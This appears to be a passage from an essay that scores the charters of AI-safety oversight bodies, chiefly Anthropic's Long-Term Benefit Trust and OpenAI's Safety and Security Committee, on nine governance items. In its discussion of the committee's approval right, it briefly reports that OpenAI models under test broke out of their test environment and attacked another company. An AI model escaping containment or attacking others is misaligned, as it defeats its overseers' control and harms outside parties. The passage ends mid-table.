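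Members who own shares in the company lose money when they delay a launch, and members who hope to work there later may avoid making enemies. Neither the CWN index nor the New York Stock Exchange's test covers future employment. A ban on owning the company's shares would still let a member hold shares in its chip suppliers, which also profit from its launches.

Power over releases depends on what counts as a release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing of a model finished only after a period of broad internal use. A veto over public launches would not address the risks of a model already in use throughout the company. Even a veto that covers internal use needs a rule on overrides. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that anyone who overrides a pause should have to give their name and reasons before the release.

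The right to information matters because members can't use a veto sensibly if they don't know what the tests found. A right to every document isn't enough, because management could send thousands of pages the evening before a launch. Employees can tell members what to look for, but only if they can contact members without going through management. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 10 out of 10 for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives, and gave Anthropic 0. The institute also gives 0 when it finds no information, so this score doesn't prove that Anthropic has no such channel.

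A body without its own staff has to rely on the company's analysis of the company's tests. Even if the company provided ten analysts, it could remain their employer, and their promotions would then depend on the managers whose work they checked. An early precedent for scoring such dependence is a 1988 index of twelve central banks by Robin Bade and Michael Parkin. According to Adrian and colleagues, it scored whether the government controlled the bank's budget, its board's salaries and the use of its profits.

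Sharma also says that before approving a launch, a board should ask the chief financial officer what a 90-day delay would cost. If a delay would cause a financial crisis, members will be under pressure to approve the release even if their own office is well funded. The scale does not measure this pressure because it comes from the company's finances, not the charter.

The scale covers amendment because every other protection lasts only as long as the charter does. A company could promise not to change the charter without the body's consent but put the important rules in a separate policy that it can change alone. A coder should therefore check which document contains each rule and score how well that document is protected against change.

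Enforcement matters for a similar reason, since a right that nobody can enforce in court depends on the company's goodwill. A charter can let outsiders sue but set conditions that few of them meet. According to Sharma, outside shareholders can enforce Anthropic's trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of a defined class of votes for a year, and they must keep that share throughout the lawsuit. The trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' special share have separate rights.

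### Budget and amendment in the Oversight Board's trust

The Oversight Board's trust agreement is a useful test of items 7 and 8 because it is public and detailed. Meta set up the trust in 2019 as a Delaware purpose trust, the same legal form as Anthropic's Trust. The body to score here is its three to six individual trustees. They protect the board's members, who make content decisions.

Meta cannot revoke the trust or take back the money it has put in, although it may swap the trust's assets for others that the trustees accept as equal in value. The trustees also manage the company that runs the board, and in that role they can tell a corporate trustee, which holds the money, to pay for the board's work. The Oversight Board agreement sets the trustees' pay at $200,000 a year, or $220,000 for the chair, adjusted for inflation, so Meta can't punish an uncooperative trustee with a pay cut.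 The arrangement deserves a score of 1 on item 7.

But Meta has no duty to add money, apart from covering certain insurance premiums if the trust runs short. If a trust like this held $90 million and the safety body spent $30 million a year, the body's budget would be secure for three years. As the balance fell, the trustees would have more and more reason to keep the company willing to pay. A company could exploit this by giving a safety body full control of a fund that is too small to last.

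The amendment clause also looks strong. Neither the trustees nor Meta can amend the agreement without the other's consent. Changes to the board's own charter need the consent of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board's members. The clause also scores 1 on item 8. However, the consent requirement lets Meta block changes that would strengthen the trustees' position.

The trustees' consent protects the agreement only if they are free to refuse it, but they have good reason to worry about losing their seats. Meta appoints them for a first term of two years and later terms of three. It can tell a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, during the last six months of any term and the first twelve months of any later term. Meta can therefore do this in 18 of the 36 months of a three-year term. A recent amendment, which the trustees must have agreed to, seems to have raised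 this from 12 months by lengthening the period after renewal from six months to twelve.

### Scoring documents that nobody has published

Parts of a safety body's charter may be secret. If an item on the nine-item scale depends on an unpublished document, the coder scores it as a range from 0 to 1. If the known scores add up to S and k items are unknown, the average across all nine items lies between S/9 and (S + k)/9. Each unknown item widens this range by 1/9, or about 0.11.

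Other scorecards produce a single number by making an assumption about missing information. The Future of Life Institute scores it as 0 in its analysis of whistleblowing policies, which gives companies a reason to publish but treats secrecy as proof of weakness. The CWN method spreads the weight of missing items over the others. This assumes that the unknown provisions are as good as the known ones, which is generous when the company decides what to publish.

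The method of scoring secret items can change the result a great deal. Suppose that five items are public and add up to 4, and the other four are secret. Scoring the secret items as 0 gives 4/9 = 0.44, and spreading their weight over the public items gives 4/5 = 0.80. The interval runs from 0.44, if every secret item scores 0, to 8/9 = 0.89, if every one scores 1. It is not a confidence interval, and a score in the middle is no more likely than one near either end. If another body's interval overlaps with it, the published documents may not be enough to rank the two.

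Partial disclosure can narrow the range of possible scores. If a company announces that members may not own its shares or work for it, but keeps the full policy private, item 4 lies between 0.5 and 1, provided the announcement is accurate. But if a coder can read every document and none gives the body a right to information, the score for that right is 0, unless the general law provides one.

### Averages and weakest items

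The plain average of the nine items has the same weakness as the CWN index, because a charter with eight good provisions can score well even if the ninth makes them useless. An alternative is to choose some items as essential and cap the average at the lowest score among them.

Removal, amendment and power over releases are reasonable choices for essential items. If any of them scores 0, the company can quickly defeat the body by dismissing its members, rewriting its charter or ignoring its advice. Appointment also matters a great deal, but members can still defy whoever appointed them if their seats are safe. Melton and Ginsburg's finding that the rules on selecting and removing judges worked only in combination gives some support to a cap, though it also suggests that appointment could be an essential item.

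A hypothetical review council shows the difference between the two totals. The council chooses its own members for five-year terms, and only a court can remove them. It can stop any release and see any document. Members cannot own shares in the company but can take a job there the day after they leave the council. Only the council can enforce its charter, and the rules on its staff and budget are secret. The company's board can amend the charter by an ordinary vote.

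The council scores 1 on appointment, term, removal, power and information, 0.5 on outside interests and enforcement, and 0 on amendment. These scores add up to 6 and the ninth is unknown, so the average lies between 6/9 and 7/9. The first column of the table shows this charter. The second shows it as if amendments needed a supermajority of shareholders, and the third as if the removal clause were also secret.

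| | Original charter | Supermajority for amendments | Supermajority, with removal clause secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain average** | 0.67 to 0.78 | 0.72 to 0.83 | 0.61 to 0.83 |
| **Total capped by weakest essential item** | 0 | 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |

The average makes the original council look strong, although the board could abolish its veto at the next meeting. The capped total of 0 accounts for that risk, but it gives the council the same score as a body that scores 0 on everything. In practice, the council might stop several dangerous releases before anyone dared to amend its charter, particularly if the amendment would be public and embarrassing.

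The capped total also depends more on individual judgments. If two coders disagree by one step on a single item, the average changes by 0.06, but the capped total can change by 0.5. A secret document can have a similar effect, as the removal clause does in the table. Publishing both totals with the nine separate scores is therefore safer, because readers who would choose different essential items can calculate their own total.

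## What the documents of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust provide

Anthropic published the Trust's governing agreement on 26 October 2026, as an exhibit to its filing for a stock market listing. For the three years before that, outsiders had to rely on the company's certificate of incorporation and its descriptions of the agreement. Under the documents in force since the listing in November, the Trust scores between 0.33 and 0.72 on the nine-item scale. The scores are based on the prospectus, the company's announcements, and published accounts of the agreement and the certificate. Where these sources don't cover a clause, the item has a range instead of a single score, although anyone can now look the clause up.

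### How the trustees could affect a decision about a model

The Trust's power over the board comes from a single share of Class T stock, which pays nothing and carries no vote on matters put to stockholders generally. According to the prospectus, the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors". Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*, an amendment filed two days before trading began, kept these terms.

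If the trustees thought a planned release was dangerous, they would first advise the directors. If the directors refused to act, the trustees could remove the Class T directors and elect others. The new majority could then instruct the chief executive or appoint a different one. The release might happen before the trustees reached the last step.

Even directors chosen by the Trust can't consider safety alone. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the company's public purpose. A director could decide in good faith that a release met this duty even if the trustees disagreed.

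The Trust's majority is also the smallest possible, four seats out of seven. Under the certificate in force in early October, as loops explains, common stockholders chose two directors (Dario and Daniela Amodei), holders of voting preferred stock chose one, and the Trust chose four. Until the Trust filled a vacancy among its seats, its directors were only three of the six on the board, so they lacked a majority of the votes, and the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, reviewed the Trust's influence in 2026 and answered "Kinda" to the question of whether it really elects a majority.

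The certificate written for the listing gives the Trust the right to elect a majority of directors, but Sharma reports that one of those seats has additional approval requirements. Sharma does not name the approver. If the founders could reject every candidate for that seat, the board would be left with three directors elected by the Trust and three others, and any tie-breaking vote held by the chief executive would decide disputed questions. If the approver is independent of the founders and managers, the requirement would limit the Trust much less.

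### What outsiders could read, and when

Anthropic's September 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, described one-year terms for trustees and a power over board seats that would grow to cover a majority. The company's outside lawyers published their account of the Trust the following month. Both mentioned that stockholders could change the arrangement, but neither included the Trust agreement.

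The certificate of incorporation was easier to get, because companies have to file it with the state of Delaware. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch obtained the current certificate and its past versions in 2024. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* shows that the growth of the Trust's power depended partly on fundraising, with one step tied to the board's finding that the company had raised $6 billion. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 version gave the company's aim as the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that every later version up to 2024 used different wording. The purpose the trustees serve has therefore changed once, before the Trust existed in its present form.

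Anthropic amended the certificate again in September 2026, reducing the Trust's holding from 1,000 Class T shares to one without changing its power. Converting Class T stock into ordinary common stock required the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. In the post, loops found nothing in the certificate that let other stockholders override the Trust, and inferred that any way to dismantle it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. A second unpublished contract, the Voting Agreement, might have obliged the Trust to choose particular directors.

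That same month, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking stockholders to give its founders collective control of most corporate votes. On 22 October, Bilanz still described the Trust as opaque. Four days later, Anthropic filed its registration statement with 33 exhibits, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The exhibits included the proposed certificate (Exhibit 3.3) and the trust agreement (Exhibit 99.1).

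Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, and trading was due to start the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The sale closed on 20 November. The prospectus provided for the founders' special share to be issued immediately before closing, so by early December the current balance of power had been in place for about two weeks.

### What the founders' votes reach

Anthropic's new share structure has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

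| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

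The seven co-founders hold the Class F share through a company called the Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the general vote, so its number of votes changes as other shares are issued or retired. If the other shares carry V votes in total, the Class F share carries 0.501/0.499 × V, or about 1.004V. Selling more shares to the public therefore doesn't dilute the founders' control.

With 50.1% of the vote, the founders elect the three directors whom the Trust does not choose and decide shareholder proposals. Their majority does not apply to the Class T seats, so Popular AI warns against adding it to the Trust's majority as if both were shares of one vote. The Trust and the Founder LLC can together elect every director, so public investors normally can't choose any.

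No single founder controls the Class F share. If a majority of the continuing founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if the founders were deadlocked and Class A holders voted 70 to 30 in favour of a proposal, the Class F votes would also split 70 to 30, and the other stockholders would in effect decide.

The Class F share disappears once most of the founders have left. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic at that stage. But if the new terms apply to the Class T directors, the Trust could need up to three years to replace them all through elections. Its separate right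 to remove directors would then matter more than it does now.

The Trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from some of the usual requirements, including having an independent committee for nominations and governance. Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chair of its board, on that committee. The Trust's power is supposed to keep management in check, but here it allows a manager to help oversee the company's governance.

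### The safety committee and the Responsible Scaling Policy

The board has a safety and risk committee, which helps oversee the safety and security of models. Its two members at the time of the filing, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both held seats that the Trust fills. The committee may be the trustees' best way to learn about a model in detail, but its members are directors with duties to the company. Neither the Reuters report nor Sharma's account suggests that they must tell the trustees what they learn, or describes a power to veto a release.

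The Trust has a more direct role under the Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how Anthropic manages catastrophic risks. Anthropic assesses these risks in a Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether the assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risks that other developers' systems unavoidably pose, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report.

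For example, tests might show that a new model gives real help to cyberattackers, but that rivals already sell models that help them just as much. Anthropic could then argue that releasing its model would make little difference. A company under competitive pressure will often find this argument attractive, so it makes sense to require approval from people without a financial stake. The trustees could refuse to approve the report, which is closer to a veto than any power they have over directors.

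But the exception is narrow, because a Risk Report that rests mainly on Anthropic's own safeguards does not need the Trust's approval, however weak those safeguards are. Whoever writes the report can also influence whether it "relies heavily" on the comparison with rivals. Sharma asks who ensures that the company obtains the required approvals, and how it would resolve a disagreement between management, the board and the Trust. The rule is also in a company policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, while the Trust's power over directors is in the certificate of incorporation.

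### Whether stockholders could make the Trust powerless

From 2023 to 2025, the main objection to the Trust was that stockholders could override it. The company's announcement allowed changes without the trustees' consent "if sufficiently large supermajorities of the stockholders agree", but didn't give their size. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold a large fraction of the shares. If these investors could easily reach the threshold, the trustees would have little reason to confront them, so the override could keep the Trust passive without anyone using it.

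Morley and colleagues had explained that the company could enforce the Trust, as could stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* also objects to this right, saying that it is vague and sounds like another way to subvert the Trust.

Morley and colleagues had defended the override as a "failsafe" against the trustees, who control most of the board and choose their own successors. Without an override, nobody could correct them if they used their power badly. The company also regarded the Trust as an experiment, and a new kind of institution may contain mistakes that its own members don't want to fix. The required supermajority would rise over time, making the override harder to use as the Trust became established. These reasons rebut the charge that the override was there only to protect profits, but how easily investors could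 use it depended on numbers the lawyers didn't give.

The certificates set voting thresholds for changing the provisions on the Trust, and by September 2026 they also gave the Trust a veto over the conversion of its stock. However, the trust agreement could still have allowed a way around these protections. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still described the investors' ability to terminate the Trust as a "kill switch", in an article about an academic paper that nevertheless rated Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's.

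The founders' Class F share has since given them 50.1% of any vote in which it counts, so the other stockholders can't reach even a simple majority without them. To change the Trust in a vote that requires a fraction T of the total, the founders would need (T − 0.501)/0.499 of the other votes. For illustrative thresholds of 75% and 85%, that is about half and about 70% of those votes, respectively. Many of the company's strategic partners also hold Class N stock, which has no ordinary votes. A hostile vote led by Amazon and Google is therefore much less plausible than it seemed in 2024.

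The coalition that now matters more is the founders and the employees, who, according to Mowshowitz, can overrule the Trust if they act together. The employees vote through their Class E stock. Two of the founders run the company, so the power to overrule the Trust belongs partly to the people it is supposed to check. Needing the employees' votes is a real obstacle to overruling the Trust if employees value the company's mission more than a quick release. But their jobs depend on management, and the prospectus bars only the co-founders from holding Class E stock, so senior managers who are not founders may vote too.

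The published agreement also makes the right to enforce the Trust much clearer. Outside investors must hold 10% of the voting power of the "Non-Trust Voting Shares" for a year before they can sue. Those shares exclude the founders' share and any shares the trustees own.

Very few investors could pass this test. Anthropic (2026) reported a public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, worth about $93.5 billion. A buyer of all of them would reach 10% only if all the shares that count towards the threshold were worth less than $935 billion. Reuters gave an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion for the whole company. Even a buyer who reached 10% would have to wait until November 2027 to sue. Rijo reports that Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%, but any of that stake held as Class N stock would probably not count towards the threshold.

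The strict test makes it harder for investors to challenge the Trust in court, and equally hard for outsiders to defend it. Morley and colleagues wrote that the trustees must ensure the company combines its pursuit of profit with its mission. An investor who met the test might therefore sue trustees for neglecting profit as well as for neglecting safety. The agreement limits the old worry about enforcement to very large, long-term investors, but does not completely remove it.

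Investors can also put pressure on a company without voting or suing. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo. If a delayed release meant missing a target, the directors might have to weigh losing that money against the trustees' advice. No clause in the trust agreement could fully protect the trustees from this, because the pressure falls on the company.

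### The nine scores

The table gives the scores an outsider could have assigned just before the 26 October filing and the scores for the arrangement in force since the listing.

| Item | Before the filing | Since the listing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Appointment | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2. Term | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3. Removal | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 4. Outside interests and later employment | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 5. Power over releases | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
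| 6. Right to information | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 7. Own staff and budget | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 8. Amendment | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 9. Enforcement | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| **Plain average** | 0.33 to 0.78 | 0.33 to 0.72 |
| **Total capped by weakest essential item** | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |

**Appointment.** The trustees elect new trustees after consulting the company. When they chose a new member in January 2026, Anthropic (2026) again said they had consulted the company. On this scale, required consultation counts as a share in the decision, so the score is 0.5. A coder who regarded the consultation as a courtesy would give 1, which would add 0.06 to the average.

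**Term.** One-year terms are too short for full marks, but the Trust earns 0.5 because fellow trustees decide on renewal. This assumes the agreement keeps the term announced in 2023. Annual elections protect the trustees as a group better than they protect individual trustees. If management won over three of five trustees, those three could replace the other two within a year, without the company dismissing anyone.

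**Removal.** Sharma's account of the agreement covers enforcement but not the removal of trustees during their term, so the score could be anything from 0, if the company can dismiss them at will, to 1, if only fellow trustees or a court can. The Trust's right to remove directors doesn't count here, because it doesn't protect the trustees' own seats.

**Outside interests.** The prospectus describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", and Anthropic stated in July 2026 that they hold no equity. The prospectus's description also suggests that they draw no salary from the company, so the score is at least 0.5. It would rise to 1 if the agreement also made trustees wait a year before working for Anthropic or its main investors.

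The prospectus supports a score of 0.5 for power over releases because it confirms that the Trust can elect and remove a majority of directors. Before the prospectus was filed, it was unclear whether the Voting Agreement dictated the Trust's choice of directors, which would have left the Trust able to do little more than advise. The score assumes that the extra approval required for one seat doesn't let the founders block that majority. The Trust can't score 1, because it can veto a release only in the one case that the Responsible Scaling Policy covers, and the founders and employees together can overrule it.

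The Trust's documents score 0.5 on **information** because they provide for specified notices and reports. The September certificate required the company to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The trustees must also see any Risk Report that needs their approval. A right to see any document and speak to staff would raise the score to 1.

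The company's announcements describe the trustees' expertise, and Sharma's account covers their legal rights, but neither shows whether the Trust has its own analysts or who sets its budget. The Trust has four or five trustees and the company releases several models a year, so staff and budget may matter as much in practice as the rules on elections.

The supermajority requirement for amending the Trust, as described in 2023, scored 0.5. The new score depends on what majority of employees is required. If the founders need a supermajority of Class E to change the Trust, the score stays at 0.5. If an ordinary majority of employees is enough, the arrangement falls between two anchors and gets the lower score, 0. Employees are not an outside authority, and the founders control their own vote.

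**Enforcement.** The trustees can enforce the agreement, and so can outside investors who pass the 10% test. Either is enough for a score of 0.5. The score would be higher if a public authority or another independent outsider had a clear right to sue. Investors are an odd choice to enforce the agreement, since the Trust is supposed to be independent of them.

### What publication changed

The interval narrowed only from 0.33–0.78 to 0.33–0.72, which seems little for a document that critics had wanted for three years. The filing removed doubts about the Trust's power over directors and about who can enforce the agreement, which narrowed the interval by 0.11. But the company also gave its founders and employees new votes at the same time, which raised a doubt about amendment and widened the interval by 0.06.

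Publication revealed some good things about the Trust, even though the lower end is 0.33. If the old rule on amendment had stayed in place, the interval would have become 0.39 to 0.72. An outsider who compared only the totals before and after would miss this, because the filing both disclosed existing rules and introduced new ones.

Before October, the clause on removal was secret, so outsiders could not find out what it provided. Now that it has been published in Exhibit 99.1, a coder can settle the question by scoring it, and two coders can compare their readings. Removal and staffing account for 0.22 of the remaining width of 0.39, so those are the clauses to score first.

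Who can remove trustees affects the capped total even more. If the company can dismiss them at will, the total is 0 regardless of the scores on other items. If only fellow trustees or a court can dismiss them, the total depends on the employees' vote. It is 0.50 if changing the Trust takes a supermajority of Class E, and 0 if an ordinary majority is enough.

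## What the documents of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee provide

The SSC can halt the release of a model, while Anthropic's trustees can do so in one narrow case at most. But the SSC is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and nine of that board's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. On the nine-item scale, the SSC scores between 0.39 and 0.83, compared with 0.33 to 0.72 for the Trust. The SSC's range is wide because OpenAI has not published the resolution that gives the committee its powers, the contract that extends those powers to the company, or any rules on members' terms and removal.

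### From recommendations to a right of approval

In May 2024, OpenAI's board gave the new committee 90 days to review the company's safeguards and send recommendations to the full board. Altman sat on both the committee and the board, so he could help write the recommendations and help decide whether to follow them.

On 15 September 2024 the board granted the committee new powers in a unanimous written consent, a resolution that every director signs instead of voting at a meeting. OpenAI announced the change the next day and named Zico Kolter as chair and Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as the other members. OpenAI did not mention in the announcement that Altman had left the committee, but Morris (2024) reported it in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*.

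According to the announcement, the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board" and could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. It is unclear from this whether the committee could delay a release alone or needed the agreement of the board, where Altman still had a vote. The following February, in an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee had this authority and did not mention the board. The written consent would probably settle the question, but only OpenAI and the authorities are likely to have seen it.

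The restructuring of October 2025 gave the company its own board, while the SSC stayed with the nonprofit. A committee of one corporation's board has no automatic authority over another corporation, so the nonprofit and the company needed a contract. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires that contract to give the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

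Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements with the states largely confirmed authority the committee already had. The memorandum's wording supports this, since it describes the power to halt releases as one that the SSC "has and will continue to have". The main change was that OpenAI now had an obligation to public authorities to maintain that power. Before, the board could presumably have withdrawn it with another resolution.

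### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. Both attorneys general could have opposed the restructuring. California set out its conditions in a signed memorandum, and Delaware set out its own in a "statement of no objection", which the Delaware Department of Justice has summarised. The table lists the promises most relevant to the SSC, with durations taken from the California memorandum.

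| Promise | How long it lasts | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The SSC can require mitigations, "up to and including halting the release" | No end date | The Foundation, after notifying California of any material change |
| The SSC has a contractual right of approval | Depends on the contract | The company and the Foundation, which must promptly send California any material amendment |
| The SSC's chair stays off the company's board but can observe all its meetings | No end date | The Foundation and California together |
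| One more Foundation director serves only on the Foundation's board | Due within a year, with no minimum duration | The Foundation and California together |
| The company gives the Foundation reasonable staff and resources free of charge | Until the Foundation agrees in writing to end the arrangement | The company and the Foundation, within the limits of the memorandum |
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | As long as it holds its Class N stock | The Foundation, after 21 days' notice to California |

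OpenAI's Class N stock gives the Foundation control of the company. It is unrelated to Anthropic's Class N stock, which normally has no votes.

The memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. It sets no penalty for a breach. The only parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, so the memorandum binds the company through the nonprofit's control of it. The deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, the operating business, signed for the nonprofit, which suggests little separation between the two.

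The memorandum requires "advance notice" of changes to the SSC's authority but doesn't say how much, so a letter the day before might be enough. By contrast, OpenAI must wait 21 days after notifying California before the Foundation consents to a change of control or a reduction in its Class N rights. The memorandum also doesn't give the attorney general a veto over changes to the SSC's authority. One could argue that OpenAI can't remove the SSC's power to halt releases at all, because the SSC "will continue to have" it, and that the notice clause covers only lesser changes. A court would have to decide whether that reading is correct.

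The scope of the approval right is also uncertain. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI had never said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security". The SSC's authority to review "model development and deployment" suggests that the right extends to training and testing. Coverage of testing matters because OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked another company. A power over releases alone would not have covered those models. As of September, OpenAI's policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release predated the restructuring and did not mention the SSC's power to require mitigations.

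If the SSC refused to approve a model and the company released it anyway, the Foundation could sue under the contract or replace the company's directors, which it can do "at any time" according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be suing a company they help to run or voting on their own removal. California could also go to court, and it would not need the Foundation's directors to act.

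### Plans for a stock market listing

OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year and said safety and alignment should come first (Revell, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, 2026). The SSC's legal position has therefore not gone through changes like those that came with Anthropic's listing. Not For Private Gain found no amendments to OpenAI's certificate of incorporation between the restructuring and September.

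The memorandum has no clause on a listing, so going public would not release OpenAI from its promises. The company would generally need the Foundation's written approval to create new shares that vote on directors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would survive a listing. A listing could also let outsiders read the SSC's contract, since OpenAI might have to publish it, just as Anthropic's filing made its trust agreement public.

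### The same people on two boards

At the time of the restructuring, the Foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter also served on the company's board. OpenAI said it wanted this overlap "to avoid fragmented governance". In July 2026, two more directors joined both boards. By late October, after Christiano had joined only the Foundation's board, nine of its eleven directors (82%) sat on both, according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*.

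*OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement for a second director who serves only the Foundation, though barely. The Delaware summary supports this, because it requires only that there be two such directors. California's memorandum, however, refers to "at least one current NFP director", where NFP means the nonprofit. If "current" means in office when OpenAI signed, Christiano doesn't qualify, and one of the other directors should have left the company's board. OpenAI's statement that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation fits that reading. But "current" could also mean in office at the deadline, which Christiano was. The practical difference is small, because moving one of the ten existing directors would still have left an overlap of eight in ten.

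The SSC has five members if Christiano's arrival is the only change in its membership since O'Brien described it in November 2025. Three of them (D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman) also sit on the company's board, while Kolter and Christiano do not. If the SSC decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano need one of the other three to stop a release. Before September, Kolter needed two of the three.

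The SSC has some independence from management because no manager sits on it, although Altman has a vote on the board it belongs to. Outside investors have no vote on the Foundation's directors, because OpenAI incorporated the nonprofit in 2015 as a non-stock corporation, which has no shareholders. But the SSC isn't independent of the company's board, whose members hold three of the committee's five seats.

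A defender of the overlap could say that it hardly matters, since directors must consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security, whichever board they are sitting on. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) treated this duty as the most important concession the states had won. Directors who serve on both boards also know the company better, and can't later claim they weren't told about the SSC's concerns.

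However, a director under this duty must still judge whether something is a safety question. A director who approved a revenue plan at the company in March may find it hard to see a problem with the June launch that the plan relies on. The memorandum requires annual training to remind directors who serve on both boards that their duties are to the mission. The company's own chief compliance officer provides this training, together with outside lawyers.

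The Foundation is also an investor. It held 26% of the company after the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain's lower estimate of the stake's current value is about $190 billion. A delay that reduced the company's value by 1% would cost the Foundation $1.9 billion on paper, more than the $1 billion minimum it planned to spend in the year from March 2026. The SSC may not consider that loss, but its members will probably be aware of it.

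The overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's board also makes SSC members' seats less secure. Six of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on the company's board but not on the SSC. If the Foundation's bylaws let a simple majority choose committee members, those six could replace the entire SSC without the vote of anyone on it. Before the July appointments, there were only four such directors out of eight, which is not a majority. California's notice requirement covers changes to the SSC's authority but might not cover replacing its members. The chair would still have to come from outside the company's board, and replacing the whole committee would attract a lot of attention.

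Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. His claim is about the nonprofit's behaviour, and Kolter has since testified that the SSC formally requested two delays. The documents support the more limited criticism that the SSC has real legal power over the company, but the company's directors have most of the votes on how to use that power and on who keeps a seat.

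### The nine scores

The scores below first apply the scale's definition of a principal narrowly. Under this reading, neither an outside director who also sits on the company's board nor the Foundation, as a shareholder, counts as a principal.

The memorandum doesn't specify how the SSC's members are appointed. If the Foundation's board chooses them, as boards normally do for their committees, Altman has a share in the choice, with one vote in eleven, so **appointment** scores 0.5. OpenAI has not published any **term** of office. A fixed term of at least two years would score 0.5 and anything shorter would score 0. Altman's vote on renewals rules out a score of 1.

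No published document covers the **removal** of members, so this item could score anything from 0 to 1. A score of 1 is unlikely, because a board can usually change its own committees. The memorandum names Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring but doesn't protect the position afterwards.

The score for **outside interests and later employment** is also between 0 and 1. OpenAI promised "conflict of interest policies" but has not disclosed their contents, and a ban on owning OpenAI shares would not cover many outside interests. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that he also holds shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that won a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum.

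The words "halting the release of models or AI systems" justify a score of at least 0.5 for **power over releases**. The score is 1 if no principal can override the committee, but the phrase "along with the full board" in the 2024 announcement leaves some doubt about that.

The SSC's chair receives "all information regularly shared with the PBC Board" (the company's board) and anything else that board receives about safety. This guarantees specified reports, so **information** scores at least 0.5, but the chair still depends on what managers tell the company's directors. The Foundation also has a right to reasonable access to the company's employees and research. The unpublished services agreement might extend this access to the SSC in time for it to act, which would raise the score to 1.

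The same agreement affects **staff and budget**. If the company and the Foundation disagree about what resources the Foundation needs, the decision of the Foundation's board "shall control". This is better than letting the company decide, but the right belongs to the Foundation, not the SSC. The score is therefore 0.5 unless the unpublished terms give the SSC its own staff and a secure budget. The item measures what the documents provide, so the lack of public evidence of dedicated staff doesn't lower the score.

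**Amendment** scores 0.5 because OpenAI must give notice of "any material changes to the SSC's authority". The score would be the same if a court decided that OpenAI needed California's consent for such changes. **Enforcement** scores 1 because California can sue OpenAI in a court whose jurisdiction both have accepted. How useful that power is depends on whether the attorney general at the time is willing to sue one of the state's largest companies.

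### The two charters compared

| Item | Trust | SSC |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Appointment | 0.5: trustees choose, after consulting the company | 0.5: the Foundation's board chooses, and Altman has a vote |
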